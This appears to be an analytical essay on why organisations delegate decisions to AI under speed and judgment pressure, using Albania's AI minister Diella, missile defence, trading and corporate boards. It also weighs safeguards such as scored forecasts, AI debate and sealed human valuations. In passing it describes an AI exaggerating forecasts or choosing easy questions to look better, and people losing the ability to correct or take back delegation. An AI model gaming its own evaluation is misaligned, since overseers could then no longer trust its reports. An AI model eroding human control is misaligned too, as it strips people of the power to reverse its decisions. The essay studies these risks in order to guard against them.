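In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, gave the title of minister to Diella, an AI system that had started in January as a chatbot on the government's website. He promised that it would make public tenders, in which companies bid for government contracts, "100% incorruptible".

The title of minister didn't give Diella even formal authority. According to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025), the decree that set up the cabinet made Rama responsible for the "virtual minister", and Albania's constitution requires every minister to be a natural person. A month after the appointment, Diella was still giving users simple answers, and there was no evidence that it played a real part in decisions.

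Most of what has happened since has been preparation. At a 2026 press conference published by the Albanian Government Council of Ministers, Rama said that experts had written 450 pages of technical specifications for an AI procurement system, that the World Bank had raised no objection, and that the government was ready to start building. According to the Media and Information Agency's undated notice *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*, the economy minister aims to bring AI into procurement in autumn of the following year. In August 2026, IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* reported that the government had not yet fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders.

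24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* (2026) reported that Diella presented a new model of centralised procurement in a video message on November 17, 2026. Koha Jonë's *Rama prezanton sistemin e ri të prokurimeve* (2026) described AI's risk analysis under this model in the future tense. Kokonozi's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* (2026) reported that a second assistant, Gjoni, will soon join Diella. None of these accounts describes Diella awarding or rejecting a bid. Fourteen months after its appointment, Diella therefore seems to have much less influence over decisions than an ordinary AI adviser whose proposals a board always accepts.

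That could change if the government builds what Rama described. The system would collect companies' data from more than 40 public registers, help write the specifications, calculate the maximum price and evaluate the bids. Anyone with an objection could have the whole process reviewed by hand. In the model's terms, e would be high, and E would depend on how often someone objected and whether the reviewing officials still knew how to judge a bid. Diella would then have real authority over most tenders, whether or not it was still called a minister.

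Some of that authority would belong to the people who build the system and decide how it scores bids. Prosecutors have accused senior officials at the agency that developed Diella of rigging other tenders for kickbacks, IntelliNews reports. The investigation is ongoing, nobody has been indicted, and Diella's own development is not among the suspect tenders. But an official who can no longer tamper with one company's paperwork might still be able to influence the criteria for every bidder, and a minister who signs the results would have little chance of noticing.

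## Which pressure does more to defeat cautious sequencing?

Judgment-driven pressure probably defeats cautious sequencing in more domains than speed-driven pressure does. To delegate cautiously, an organisation needs time for a human to approve each decision, evidence about the AI before giving it more authority, a way to take that authority back, and the ability to hold back while rivals go ahead. Speed-driven pressure does more to weaken human approval and puts organisations that hold back at a greater disadvantage, while judgment-driven pressure does more to weaken the evidence and the chance of reversal.

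### The case for speed

In the earlier model, an approval step cut the value of the battery's decision from 0.90 to 0.09, but the board's only from 0.70 to 0.686. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) treats a shortage of time as a limit on what a worker can do at all. The worker hands a share d of a task to an AI, does the rest by hand, and checks the AI's part with intensity s. If the whole task takes C_w by hand and checking takes C_v(s), the worker can choose only combinations that fit the time available, τ:

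(1 − d)C_w + dC_v(s) ≤ τ

Suppose a task takes ten minutes by hand, a thorough check of the AI's work takes six, and a quick look takes one. With twelve minutes, the worker can choose any of these. With five, the worker has to delegate more than half the task and settle for a lighter check, whether or not they trust the AI.

Holding back also causes visible losses sooner when the pressure is speed. A trading firm that waits for human approval loses the next trade to a faster firm and can see the loss in its accounts by evening. A military that waits may lose a city. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that a military that declines to adopt superior AI may look irresponsible. A board that ignores good AI advice loses value too, but nobody can detect that loss from a handful of acquisitions.

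Cautious sequencing means delegating low-stakes decisions to AI first and high-stakes ones later, but some high-stakes decisions can't wait. An army already under missile attack can't spend ten years letting software sort spare parts before trusting it with interceptors.

Pressure for speed has already led firms to delegate trading much earlier than a cautious sequence would. Sisodia's grid puts trading after document summaries and meeting follow-up, and Tomašev and colleagues list executing a financial trade among the irreversible tasks that call for stricter safeguards. By the late 2000s, Aldridge notes, high-frequency firms had taken over market making on most exchanges. That was many years before banks had software that could write a usable summary of a meeting. The risk was smaller than this order suggests, because each trade is small and a firm can cap how much a program may lose.

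### The case for judgment

Speed-driven pressure ends when people have enough time to decide. A country with hidden submarines has removed most of this pressure, and so has a company that has separated its network. Judgment-driven pressure continues however much time people have, because even with three months to decide, they don't want to decide worse than a rival.

The judgment term also grows more as AI improves. In the model, the speed term has a ceiling, since a machine that already decides in time can't save any more value by deciding sooner. If the quality of the board's AI rises from 0.70 to 0.90, the speed term rises only from 0.014 to 0.018, while the judgment term triples from 0.098 to 0.294. Rivals can still raise the speed term by shortening the time available, as in the targeting loop described earlier.

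*Gradual Disempowerment* describes a cycle that could start before AI is better than people at anything. Companies that expect capable AI invest less in training people, and then need AI more.

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) suggests that fear of an adversary's AI may speed up the delegation of strategic decisions more than progress in AI itself does. It points out that cyber operations are carried out quickly but move slowly at the level of strategy, where officials have to work out what they and their allies want. Even full delegation might not remove the delay, because someone would still have to find out what people with different and unstated aims would accept.

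In *Delegation and Verification Under AI*, a worker who overestimates the AI's chance of success delegates too much even without a time limit. Unlike the worker with only five minutes, this worker could have checked thoroughly but chose not to. A worker who underestimates the AI's chance of success does more by hand.

Mistakes made at speed are often easier to notice, which helps people reverse the delegation. After a Patriot destroyed the F/A-18 in 2003, the Air Force took firing decisions back from the batteries. If a board's AI chooses slightly worse acquisitions than the directors would have, they get no such warning, and they lose practice. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) describes a tipping point after which it no longer makes sense to rely on human decisions, followed by a gradual loss of skills. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) compares dependence on AI to dependence on power grids,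 which nobody can shut off without immense harm.

According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), people routinely delegate decisions while keeping the ability to change the objectives, the rules and who has authority, and the existential danger comes from losing that ability permanently. By that standard, a bank could let AI approve every loan and remain in control, as long as it kept staff who could judge a loan and managers who could return the work to them. None of these three works measures how quickly real organisations lose that ability. Speed-driven delegation can also erode it, as it did when the US Army cut training for its Patriot crews.

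### Seventy-one years of acquisitions

Suppose the board's AI makes the right decision 70% of the time and the directors 60%. How many decisions would it take to show that the difference isn't luck?

Researchers commonly plan a test at the 5% level with 80% power. This means that the test has a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none, and an 80% chance of detecting a difference of the assumed size when there is one. *Statistical primer*, a guide for medical researchers, gives an approximate formula for the number of cases needed in each group:

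n = [1.960 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates and p̄ is their average, 0.65. The numbers 1.960 and 0.842 come from the chosen level and power. This gives:

n = (1.960 × 0.6745 + 0.842 × 0.6708)² / 0.01 ≈ 356

If the AI and the directors each make five major decisions a year, the test takes about 71 years. If they split five decisions a year, it takes 142.

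The answer depends heavily on the size of the gap:

| AI right | Directors right | Decisions needed in each group | Years at five a year each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 60% | 1,471 | 294 |
| 70% | 60% | 356 | 71 |
| 90% | 60% | 32 | 6 |

A vastly better AI could therefore build a convincing record within a director's career. But few companies would still be using the same model after six years, and one model's record is weaker evidence about its successor.

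The board could save time by having the AI and the directors judge the same deals. If exactly one of them is right in only 20% of cases, about 155 deals would be enough, which still takes 31 years. The board would also need to know how each deal would have turned out under the opposite choice, and it usually can't.

A trading program gets evidence far sooner. Aquilina and colleagues found about one race a minute in the average FTSE 100 share, so a program that entered all of them would pass 356 in about six hours. One price jump can set off several races, so the races aren't fully independent and the firm would need more than 356, but it would still wait days rather than decades. The firm would normally compare a new program with an old one, since no person could take part in the races.

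### Should the board wait for proof?

If the AI's quality is 0.70, the board in the earlier example gains 0.112 per decision by delegating. If it is really 0.55, the board loses 0.038. Delegating is therefore better on average whenever the board thinks the first case has a probability above:

0.038 / (0.112 + 0.038) ≈ 0.25

A board that thinks the AI has slightly more than a one-in-four chance of being the better judge has a reason to delegate at once, even if the AI has no track record. Judgment-driven pressure can therefore defeat evidence-based sequencing even when no one is careless or overconfident.

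This calculation omits rare disasters, which are a main reason for cautious sequencing. Suppose the AI also has a 2% chance per decision of making a ruinous mistake that the directors would avoid, and that each such mistake loses ten times the value of a perfect decision. The expected loss is then 0.2 per decision, more than the entire gain. The board would need about 150 decisions without such a mistake to rule out a 2% rate with 95% confidence. At five decisions a year, that would take 30 years, so the board is unlikely to have the evidence when it has to choose.

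Waiting can also be a mistake. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes how leading Union generals in the American Civil War preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles to breech-loading and repeating ones, even though the newer technology was mature. The delay probably made their army less effective.

Defenders of delegation can add that the directors never proved their own 60% either. A board that demands 356 decisions from its AI is applying a test that its chairman would also fail. Kahneman and Klein (2009) say in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* that genuine intuitive skill needs a predictable environment and enough opportunity to learn it. They cite Philip Tetlock's long study of political forecasting, in which experienced experts' long-term forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers.

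This is a fair objection, but it doesn't make the two risks equal. A flaw in a widely used model can affect every company that consults it, whereas one director's bad habits affect only a few. People also have centuries of experience with how directors go wrong, and have passed laws against the most common failures.

### When more decisions don't help

Reaching 356 decisions is useful only if they resemble the decisions the AI will make next. Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, compare the setting where people learn with the setting where they apply what they learned. They call the environment *kind* if the two settings match apart from random noise, and *wicked* if they differ systematically, in which case a larger sample may not help.

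For example, a personnel manager who hires only people who score well on a test never finds out how the others would have performed. If the manager also gives the recruits excellent mentors, the mentoring helps them do well and makes the test look better than it is. A board could make the same mistake by assigning its best managers to the companies its AI chose.

In an extreme example, a New York doctor in the early 20th century was known for diagnosing typhoid early. The doctor felt patients' tongues and predicted who would develop the disease. The predictions kept coming true because the doctor's hands were spreading it, so seeing more patients would only have strengthened the doctor's reputation.

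Cautious sequencing also creates a mismatch when people use an AI's record on easy decisions to judge whether it can handle hard ones. Kahneman and Klein report that even real experts are often skilled in only part of their work. Auditors, for instance, may be good with concrete figures such as money owed by customers but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. An AI that has earned trust with those figures may still be poor at spotting fraud.

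The mismatch is worst for the highest-stakes decisions. *Giving AIs safe motivations*, an essay on controlling what AI systems aim at, calls the central difficulty "generalization without room for mistakes". Developers want an AI to reject catastrophic options, but they can't safely test this by giving it a real one. A company can face a similar problem on a smaller scale when it first lets an AI make a decision that could bankrupt the company.

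### Short windows without feedback

Feedback is plentiful when many similar decisions have clear results soon afterwards. A domain can have either plentiful feedback or a short response window without the other. Trading has both, but this is unusual, so it doesn't show that ordering delegation by evidence fails only in judgment-driven domains.

Firefighting has a short window, good cues and a lot of practice. Kahneman and Klein describe commanders who usually draw a single plan from more than a decade of real and imagined fires and run through it mentally before acting. Missile defence has a shorter window and much less practice. The Missile Defense Agency's *Ballistic Missile Defense Intercept Flight Test Record* (2018) lists 105 attempts since 2001 to destroy a target by hitting it directly, 86 of which succeeded. That is about six attempts a year, hardly more than the board's five acquisitions.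 At that rate, 356 attempts would take about 60 years.

War has since produced more evidence. In a written statement to the House Armed Services Committee, Lieutenant General Collins reports that Iran fired more than 100 ballistic missiles on April 13, 2024 and more than 200 at Israel on October 1. It attacked again in June 2025 and March 2026. The two 2024 attacks involved nearly three times as many missiles as the agency had tried to hit in 18 years of tests. Collins says the defenders defeated the attacks, but outsiders can't easily check how well each system performed. DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office, put its fuller assessment of missile defence for 2025 in a classified report.

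Even a complete record of these attacks would be weak evidence of whether a battery can recognise a friendly aircraft.

Nuclear warning leaves little time to decide. In 1983 the safeguard was Petrov's willingness to depart from protocol, which *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes as an act of disobedience. The paper raises the question of whether a military AI could allow for such disobedience. Developers could not determine when it should by testing it on past attacks, because there are no real attacks to learn from.

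Long windows can also come with quick feedback, as in the choice of AI experiments.

| Domain | Response window | Feedback | Reversibility | What cautious sequencing can still do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-frequency trading | Microseconds | Thousands of results a day | A trade is final, but small | Start each program with a low spending limit and raise it on results |
| Missile interception | Seconds to about a minute | Rare in peacetime, and thin on friendly aircraft even in war | None | Delegate by type of target, starting with those that leave no time for a human |
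| Network isolation | Seconds to half an hour | Usually by the next day | High for a laptop, low for some hospital equipment | Almost everything: start with laptops and clear signs of attack |
| Target selection | Minutes for fleeting targets, weeks for fixed ones | Hours for damage, months for its effect on the war | None | Keep independent checks for fixed targets, and delegate information-gathering first |
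| Corporate strategy | Weeks or months | A few results, after years | Low, and expensive | Keep the approval step, but expect little proof before delegating more |
| Public policy | Months or years | Slow, with disagreement about what counts as success | Often high for the rule, lower for its effects | Keep the approval step, and try reversible policies on a small scale first |

### Does each pressure defeat a different safeguard?

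The table partly supports the view that speed pressure keeps people from approving individual decisions, while judgment pressure keeps them from using evidence to choose the order in which to delegate decisions. Trading fits this pattern because nobody can approve each trade in time, but a firm can test a trading program thoroughly. Corporate strategy also fits, because a board can approve every acquisition but can't collect enough results to know when to stop requiring its approval.

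Interception is an exception, because speed defeated the approval step there and also led the Army to rely on automatic mode before it had good evidence about aircraft. Nuclear warning would have the same problem if a government automated it.

Choosing AI experiments is an exception among decisions delegated mainly for better judgment, because a laboratory can gather hundreds of results and extend an AI's authority as they come in. Army Cyber Command's task-by-task approvals suggest that parts of cyber defence can also be delegated in an order based on evidence, despite fast attackers.

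Judgment-driven pressure can also undermine human approval as a safeguard. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) notes that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority even if managers still sign off on the decisions.

Under either pressure, then, ordering by evidence fails because feedback is slow or misleading. Judgment-driven pressure still does more damage overall, because it applies to the many decisions in business and government where feedback is poor. An organisation that overrates its AI soon finds out when results come quickly, but in strategy it may never find out, so a mistaken belief in the AI can last as long as a correct one. Speed-driven pressure is harder to resist where it applies, and a mistake with missiles can be far worse than a bad acquisition. But speed-driven pressure affects fewer decisions, and people can often prepare for them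 in advance.

The strongest evidence against this ranking is that organisations still seem to follow the order. Sisodia finds that full delegation remains rare at the top layers of banking, even though AI has become much more capable. Banks may be holding back because of regulation, doubts about reliability or caution. But a count of full delegation would miss a credit committee that approves whatever its AI recommends. *HAIF* tries to prevent this by forbidding implicit delegation and requiring teams to record each task they delegate, the reason and the AI's past performance. These rules would help only if the committee recognised that it was delegating its decisions.

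### Leaving strategy until last

The most detailed published argument about when to defer to AI is about AI safety research. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* asks when developers should let AI systems manage the risks of more powerful AI, including the strategy for doing so. It predicts that avoiding deference will become "increasingly uncompetitive and infeasible", but it still describes a cautious sequence. Developers would defer on some tasks while people kept control of others. If AI were good enough at everything except strategy, people could keep making the strategic choices for a while, though this would make developers less competitive.

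The essay focuses on developers in a hurry, who would defer to AI once their best guess was that doing so beat the alternatives. That threshold could become extremely risky as time ran out. Speed-driven pressure can therefore act over months as well as seconds. Developers might have time for a human to approve each strategic decision, but rivals' progress could leave them no time to find out whether the AI was good at strategy. Redwood Research would much rather gain more time than defer in a rush.

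Faster AI only partly solves the problem. If an AI worked at 50 times human speed and would work for months after the handover, developers could first run a trial one-fifth as long and see the equivalent of several years of human work. But in fields that depend on messy conceptual reasoning, Redwood Research expects people to need many months or even years to check a project of that size. Similarly, an AI could write 356 acquisition plans in an afternoon, but the board would still have to wait years to learn which were good.

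## Which remedies fit judgment-driven pressure, and why do those for speed not carry over?

Batch auctions and speed bumps reduce the advantage of being fast. Hidden submarines and separated networks remove the need to respond quickly, and pre-approved containment lets software act alone only in a few ways people chose beforehand. None of these remedies changes whether people or AI make better decisions, so they do little for a board that consults its AI because the advice is good.

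If a regulator made every company wait three months before bidding for a competitor, the speed term would fall to zero, but the board would still gain 0.10 per decision from its AI, down from 0.112. A longer delay might help the directors think, but the AI can use the extra time too.

Making it safe to respond late doesn't help much with judgment-driven pressure either. A company with large cash reserves can survive a bad acquisition, much as a country with hidden submarines can survive a first strike. But a rival with better judgment will still buy better companies, and the gap between them will grow with each purchase.

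A fixed list of permitted actions fails for a different reason. A security team can tell its software to disconnect any laptop on which a program copies stored passwords. A board could write a similar rule for acquisitions, such as buying any competitor priced below eight times its annual profit, but it wouldn't need an AI to follow that rule. It consults the AI to learn what whoever wrote the rule didn't think of, such as a patent that is about to expire. A spending limit carries over better. The board could let the AI approve purchases under £1 million on its own, which would cap the harm from each mistake. But better judgment is worth most in decisions above the limit, and the pressure to delegate those stays the same.

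### Forecasts with dates and scores

A board may need five years to learn whether an acquisition succeeded, but some of the effects appear much sooner. The board can require the AI to include forecasts of these early effects in its recommendation, such as an 80% chance that the target company keeps its three largest customers until June and a 60% chance that combined costs fall by 5% within a year.

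One common way to grade such forecasts is the *Brier score*, which ForecastBench uses, according to *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (2025). It is the squared difference between the stated probability and what happened, counting 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. The 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the customers stay and 0.64 if they leave, and lower is better. If the real chance is r and the forecaster states p, the expected score is:

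r(1 − p)² + (1 − r)p² = (p − r)² + r(1 − r)

The last term doesn't depend on p, so the expected score is best when p equals r. Statisticians call a score with this property *proper*. An AI that exaggerates its forecasts to make a recommendation more attractive will score worse on average.

The forecasts also have to be relevant to the decision. *ForeSci* (2026) tests how well AI agents judge the future of AI research. Its grading scheme rewards forecasts that are plausible within a stated period and that include an observable sign of success and a concrete condition under which the decision would change. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) similarly advises governments to tie forecasts to strategic choices and set explicit triggers for reassessment. In this case, the board might agree to stop merging the two companies' factories if two of the three customers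 leave.

Twenty forecasts on each of five acquisitions would give the board 100 results a year instead of five. Forecasts about the same company tend to go right or wrong together, so these results would provide less information than 100 independent ones. If the correlation between results for the same company is 0.2, the 100 results are equivalent to about 100 / (1 + 19 × 0.2), or 21 independent results, which is still four times as many as before. At that rate, collecting the 356 results from the earlier example would take 17 years instead of 71.

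The board should choose the questions, because an AI that chooses its own can pick easy ones, such as whether the target will still exist in March. The board should also compare the AI with a simple alternative, such as assuming last year's trend will continue. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) warns that a system's accuracy may come from its search tools or numerical data, and that removing the language model sometimes leaves accuracy unchanged or improves it.

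The board also can't score forecasts about purchases it turns down, but it can examine the AI's written reasons before any results arrive. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) found that AI-graded explanations gave useful information about forecast accuracy, but were better for screening out weak judgments than for finding the best ones.

### Drawing lots on smaller decisions

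A company makes few acquisitions, but its purchasing department may choose hundreds of suppliers a year. The company could have the AI and the human buyers each pick a supplier for every contract, then draw lots to decide whose choice to follow. Drawing lots prevents the company from giving either side the easier contracts.

The company needs to draw lots only when the AI and the buyers disagree. Suppose they disagree on one contract in five, and that in each of these cases exactly one of the two suppliers would deliver on time. If that supplier is the AI's choice three times out of four, the success rate on disputed contracts is 75% when the company follows the AI and 25% when it follows the buyers. By the formula used earlier, about 15 disputed contracts in each group are enough to show that the difference isn't luck. This requires about 150 contracts in all, which a busy department could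 finish within months, while a board with five acquisitions a year would need 30 years.

A test like this can justify delegating the supplier contracts. It is much weaker evidence about acquisitions, because performance on easy decisions is usually a poor guide to performance on hard ones. To find out how much weaker, the company could test contracts worth £10,000, £100,000 and £1 million separately. If the AI's advantage shrinks as the contracts grow, the board has good reason to doubt that it would extend to acquisitions. A steady advantage would be mildly encouraging.

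Medical trials show that such results can be fragile. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, had 70 American doctors diagnose written cases. They scored 75% with conventional resources and 82% or 85% with a specially instructed version of GPT-4, depending on whether they or the model answered first. An earlier trial by some of the same researchers, with the same cases and scoring but an ordinary version of the model, found no significant improvement. If a change in the software's instructions can alter the result, a change from supplier contracts to acquisitions could too. Everett and colleagues treat their findings as a source of hypotheses, because real patients differ from written cases.

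Randomised comparison also doesn't reduce the pressure to delegate when the AI really is better, and may increase it. It can stop a company from delegating because it wrongly believes the AI is better, and it gives a company that does delegate a better reason for doing so.

### Two AIs and a human judge

A board that can't work out the right answer may still recognise the better of two arguments. In *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers and a human or a weaker AI decides which is right. The hope is that refuting a lie is easier than telling a convincing one. For an acquisition, one system would argue for the purchase and the other would look for its flaws.

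The newest experiment gives this some support. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people on scientific and technological subjects that few of them knew well, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half began with a false general belief about the subject. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated, each with three turns of up to 100 words.

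| Arrangement | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| One AI argues for one answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Two AIs debate, one person judges | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Two AIs debate, a panel votes, weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvements with debate were statistically significant, but the small fall with a single AI was not. The single AI most resembles an ordinary adviser, except that the researchers assigned it the wrong answer half the time. But 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. People who saw a debate also finished only nine points ahead of those who heard from one AI, because they had started lower.

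Discussion among the judges did not improve their accuracy. People in the discussion groups were right 63.0% of the time after reading a debate and 62.2% after talking it over. This suggests that directors who use debate should vote privately before discussing it.

Replacing the human judge with a weaker AI gave mixed results. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of a small model, Gemma-3-4B, from 72.3% to 47.5%. In panels of copies of one model, judges that held a correct minority view gave it up more often than judges that held a wrong one. In panels of different models, wrong minority views were given up more often. A board that saves time by letting an AI judge the debate could therefore lose much of the benefit of debate.

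Debate may also stop working as the debaters improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) summarises an earlier comparison of four oversight methods, in which debate had the highest success rate at a fixed gap in ability, but every method did worse as the overseen system grew stronger. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) warns that a human judge may be unable to tell truth from a sophisticated lie, or to follow a very long debate. It proposes that the two systems resolve their disagreement together, as people do in mediation, instead of trying to win.

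Strategic decisions are also harder to grade. Carro and colleagues could count correct answers because supersonic airliners either existed or didn't, but nobody can grade a board's decision that way on the day it votes. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), which tested subjective questions, could not measure whether judges chose correctly. It found that AI debaters were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed, so if both debaters are copies of the board's usual adviser, the debate may favour the recommendation the adviser would have given anyway. Both copies could also overlook the same fact. Using models from different developers should reduce these problems.

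### Recording the human view first

Directors can write down their own valuation before they see the AI's. This forces them to investigate and produces a dated record of where they and the AI disagreed.

People who make their own estimate before seeing an AI's can still be influenced by it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) studied pathologists estimating the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples. They gave their own estimate, then saw an AI's and moved about halfway towards it on average. Time pressure appeared to strengthen the effect. A director who moved halfway from their own £100 million valuation of a company towards an AI's £140 million would settle on £120 million. This may be reasonable, because averaging two equally accurate estimates with unrelated errors cuts the typical error by about 29%. It becomes a mistake when the AI is much less accurate than the director thinks.

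Answering before seeing the AI's answer doesn't clearly improve decisions either. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors scored 82% when they answered first and 85% when they saw the AI's answer first, a difference that could be due to chance. Those who saw the AI's answer first did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps, by 8.9 percentage points. The AI alone scored 87%.

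The same trial also found that the doctor's answers could influence the AI. The AI was supposed to analyse each case independently, but its list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases when it had already received them, compared with 3% when it answered first. So the directors should keep their valuation from the AI until it has produced its own. Otherwise its agreement will reassure them but provide little evidence that their valuation is right.

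A board could also ask for software that helps it examine hypotheses instead of recommending an answer. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) compared the two approaches in an experiment with 290 people. Both groups performed equally well, so measuring accuracy alone would not have shown that people who received recommendations required less evidence before deciding and made a different mix of errors. Experts were as susceptible to these effects as novices.

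Regular practice without the AI protects the skill that all these remedies rely on, but how much practice people need is unclear. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss in only one study, the Polish colonoscopy study described earlier. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after they used AI. The experienced doctors found growths of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before they used AI and 27.2% after they stopped. For the inexperienced doctors, the rate went from 31.9% to 36.3%. Neither change was statistically significant, but the experienced doctors' result is compatible with a fall to about 23%, so this study doesn't necessarily conflict with the Polish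 one.

Where the pressure comes from judgment, people can practice making decisions themselves without losing much. A board that makes one decision in five without its AI lowers average quality from 0.70 to 0.68, as calculated earlier, and competitors are unlikely to notice. A trading firm that made one trade in five by hand would lose all of those trades to faster competitors.

### Directors' duties and the AI Act

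Company law already makes named people answer for a board's decisions. Britain's Companies Act 2006 requires directors to exercise independent judgment and to act with reasonable care, skill and diligence. Courts generally examine how directors reached a decision instead of whether it turned out well, which suits strategic decisions, whose outcomes may take years to appear. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Supreme Court of Delaware found directors grossly negligent for approving the sale of their company at a two-hour meeting, after a 20-minute presentation and without reading the agreement. The court did so even though the buyer was paying well above the market price.

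A director who fears such a case has a reason to read the AI's analysis and question it, but the threat is weaker than it looks. A year later, Delaware let companies protect directors from paying damages for carelessness. Its law also protects directors who rely in good faith on suitable experts, though it is unclear how far courts would extend this to an AI. A board can also create good paperwork without thinking, especially if the AI drafts the questions for the minutes. If courts come to regard AI advice as normal good practice, the duty of care could even push directors to follow it, as the mock jurors' verdicts might push doctors.

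*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, override it and stop it. For some systems that identify people from biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for uses such as policing and border control.

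These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law signed in July, postponed them, partly because technical standards were late. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new dates:

- 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026, for systems used in the sensitive areas that the Act lists.
- 2 August 2028 for AI that is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device.
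- 2 August 2030 for systems already on the market that public authorities use. Other systems already on the market escape the duties unless someone substantially modifies them.

Even then, Article 14 will not cover most strategic decisions. *High-risk AI systems*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists eight sensitive areas, including employment, law enforcement, and access to essential services and benefits, but not corporate strategy. The Act may cover an AI that decides who receives a benefit, but not one that advises a minister on how large the benefit should be. There is also an exception for systems that only perform a preparatory task and pose no significant risk.

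Where the article does apply, it can make oversight possible but doesn't guarantee it. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno argue that a human in the loop also needs the time, information, incentives and mental engagement to contest the output. A manufacturer can provide an override button and a warning about automation bias, but it can't ensure that reviewers have enough time for each case or managers who welcome disagreement.

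### Could rivals agree not to delegate?

An agreement among competitors to let only humans make strategic decisions would directly address the competitive pressure, because none would lose to a rival with better AI advice. Competition law might forbid companies to make this agreement themselves, since they would be jointly giving up a better way of working, so a government might have to impose the restriction. The larger problem is checking whether competitors comply.

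An exchange can time-stamp every order and enforce a delay itself, without trusting the traders, but nobody outside a boardroom can see whether the directors made up their own minds or signed what an AI proposed.

| Commitment | What an inspector could check | How to evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Trade only in batches | The exchange's own record of every order | Trade on another exchange |
| Fire only with human approval | Software and firing logs, if the military allows it | Change the software after the inspection |
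| Give no AI a seat on the board | The public list of directors | Follow the AI's advice without giving it a seat |
| Record human views before consulting AI | Dated, sealed documents | Consult an AI privately first |
| Let people make the real decision | Almost nothing | Approve whatever the AI proposes |

If an inspector gave the same papers to the same AI and its answer matched the board's, that would prove little, because careful directors would often agree with a good AI too. The inspector couldn't identify a cheat from the results of a handful of acquisitions either.

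The less often an inspector catches cheating, the larger the penalty must be to deter it. In the earlier example, a board gains 0.112 per decision by delegating. If the inspector catches cheating only 1% of the time, the penalty must exceed 0.112 / 0.01, or about 11 times the value of a perfect decision. If the inspector always catches it, a penalty slightly above 0.112 is enough.

Competitors could instead agree on steps that leave a record, such as sealed human valuations, published forecasts and a minimum time between receiving the AI's report and voting. A determined board could still defer to its AI, but boards would be less likely to do so by accident. Following these steps would put a board at little strategic disadvantage, so it would gain less by cheating.

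### When both pressures apply

Many decisions are both urgent and difficult to judge, so a remedy for one pressure can expose the other. Suppose a hospital separates its network into sections to limit the damage an intruder can do, which gives its security analyst hours instead of minutes to respond. An AI then reports that someone is misusing a surgeon's account and proposes disconnecting the operating theatres' scheduling system. If the analyst can't tell whether the report is right, the extra time makes little difference, and the analyst will probably approve the proposal.

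An invented example shows how time and skill depend on each other. Of 100 proposals, 10 are wrong, and the table lists how many of those 10 a reviewer catches.

| Reviewer | One minute per proposal | One hour per proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Cannot judge the proposals | 0 | 1 |
| Can judge the proposals | 2 | 8 |

Reviewers catch one extra mistake with only more time, two with only better judgment, and eight with both. A hospital that tried an hour of review with untrained staff might wrongly conclude that review is useless and drop it.

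Remedies for judgment can also fail when time is short. A debate as long as those Carro and colleagues used is about 600 words and takes more than two minutes to read. A Patriot crew doesn't have two minutes, though its commanders could use a debate in peacetime to test the rules for automatic fire. Having too much to review causes similar trouble. The software company's reviewers could presumably judge code, but there was more of it than they could read. Tomašev and colleagues therefore consider it crucial to find out how many AI agents one expert can oversee without too much fatigue or too many errors.

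Nuclear retaliation may be the most serious case that involves both pressures. Hidden submarines give leaders days to respond to an attack, but they still have to find out who was responsible, and an AI may be better than their analysts at piecing together the evidence. To use those days well, the government needs analysts who have kept in practice, who write down their own conclusion before they see the AI's, and who can check the AI's against evidence of their own.
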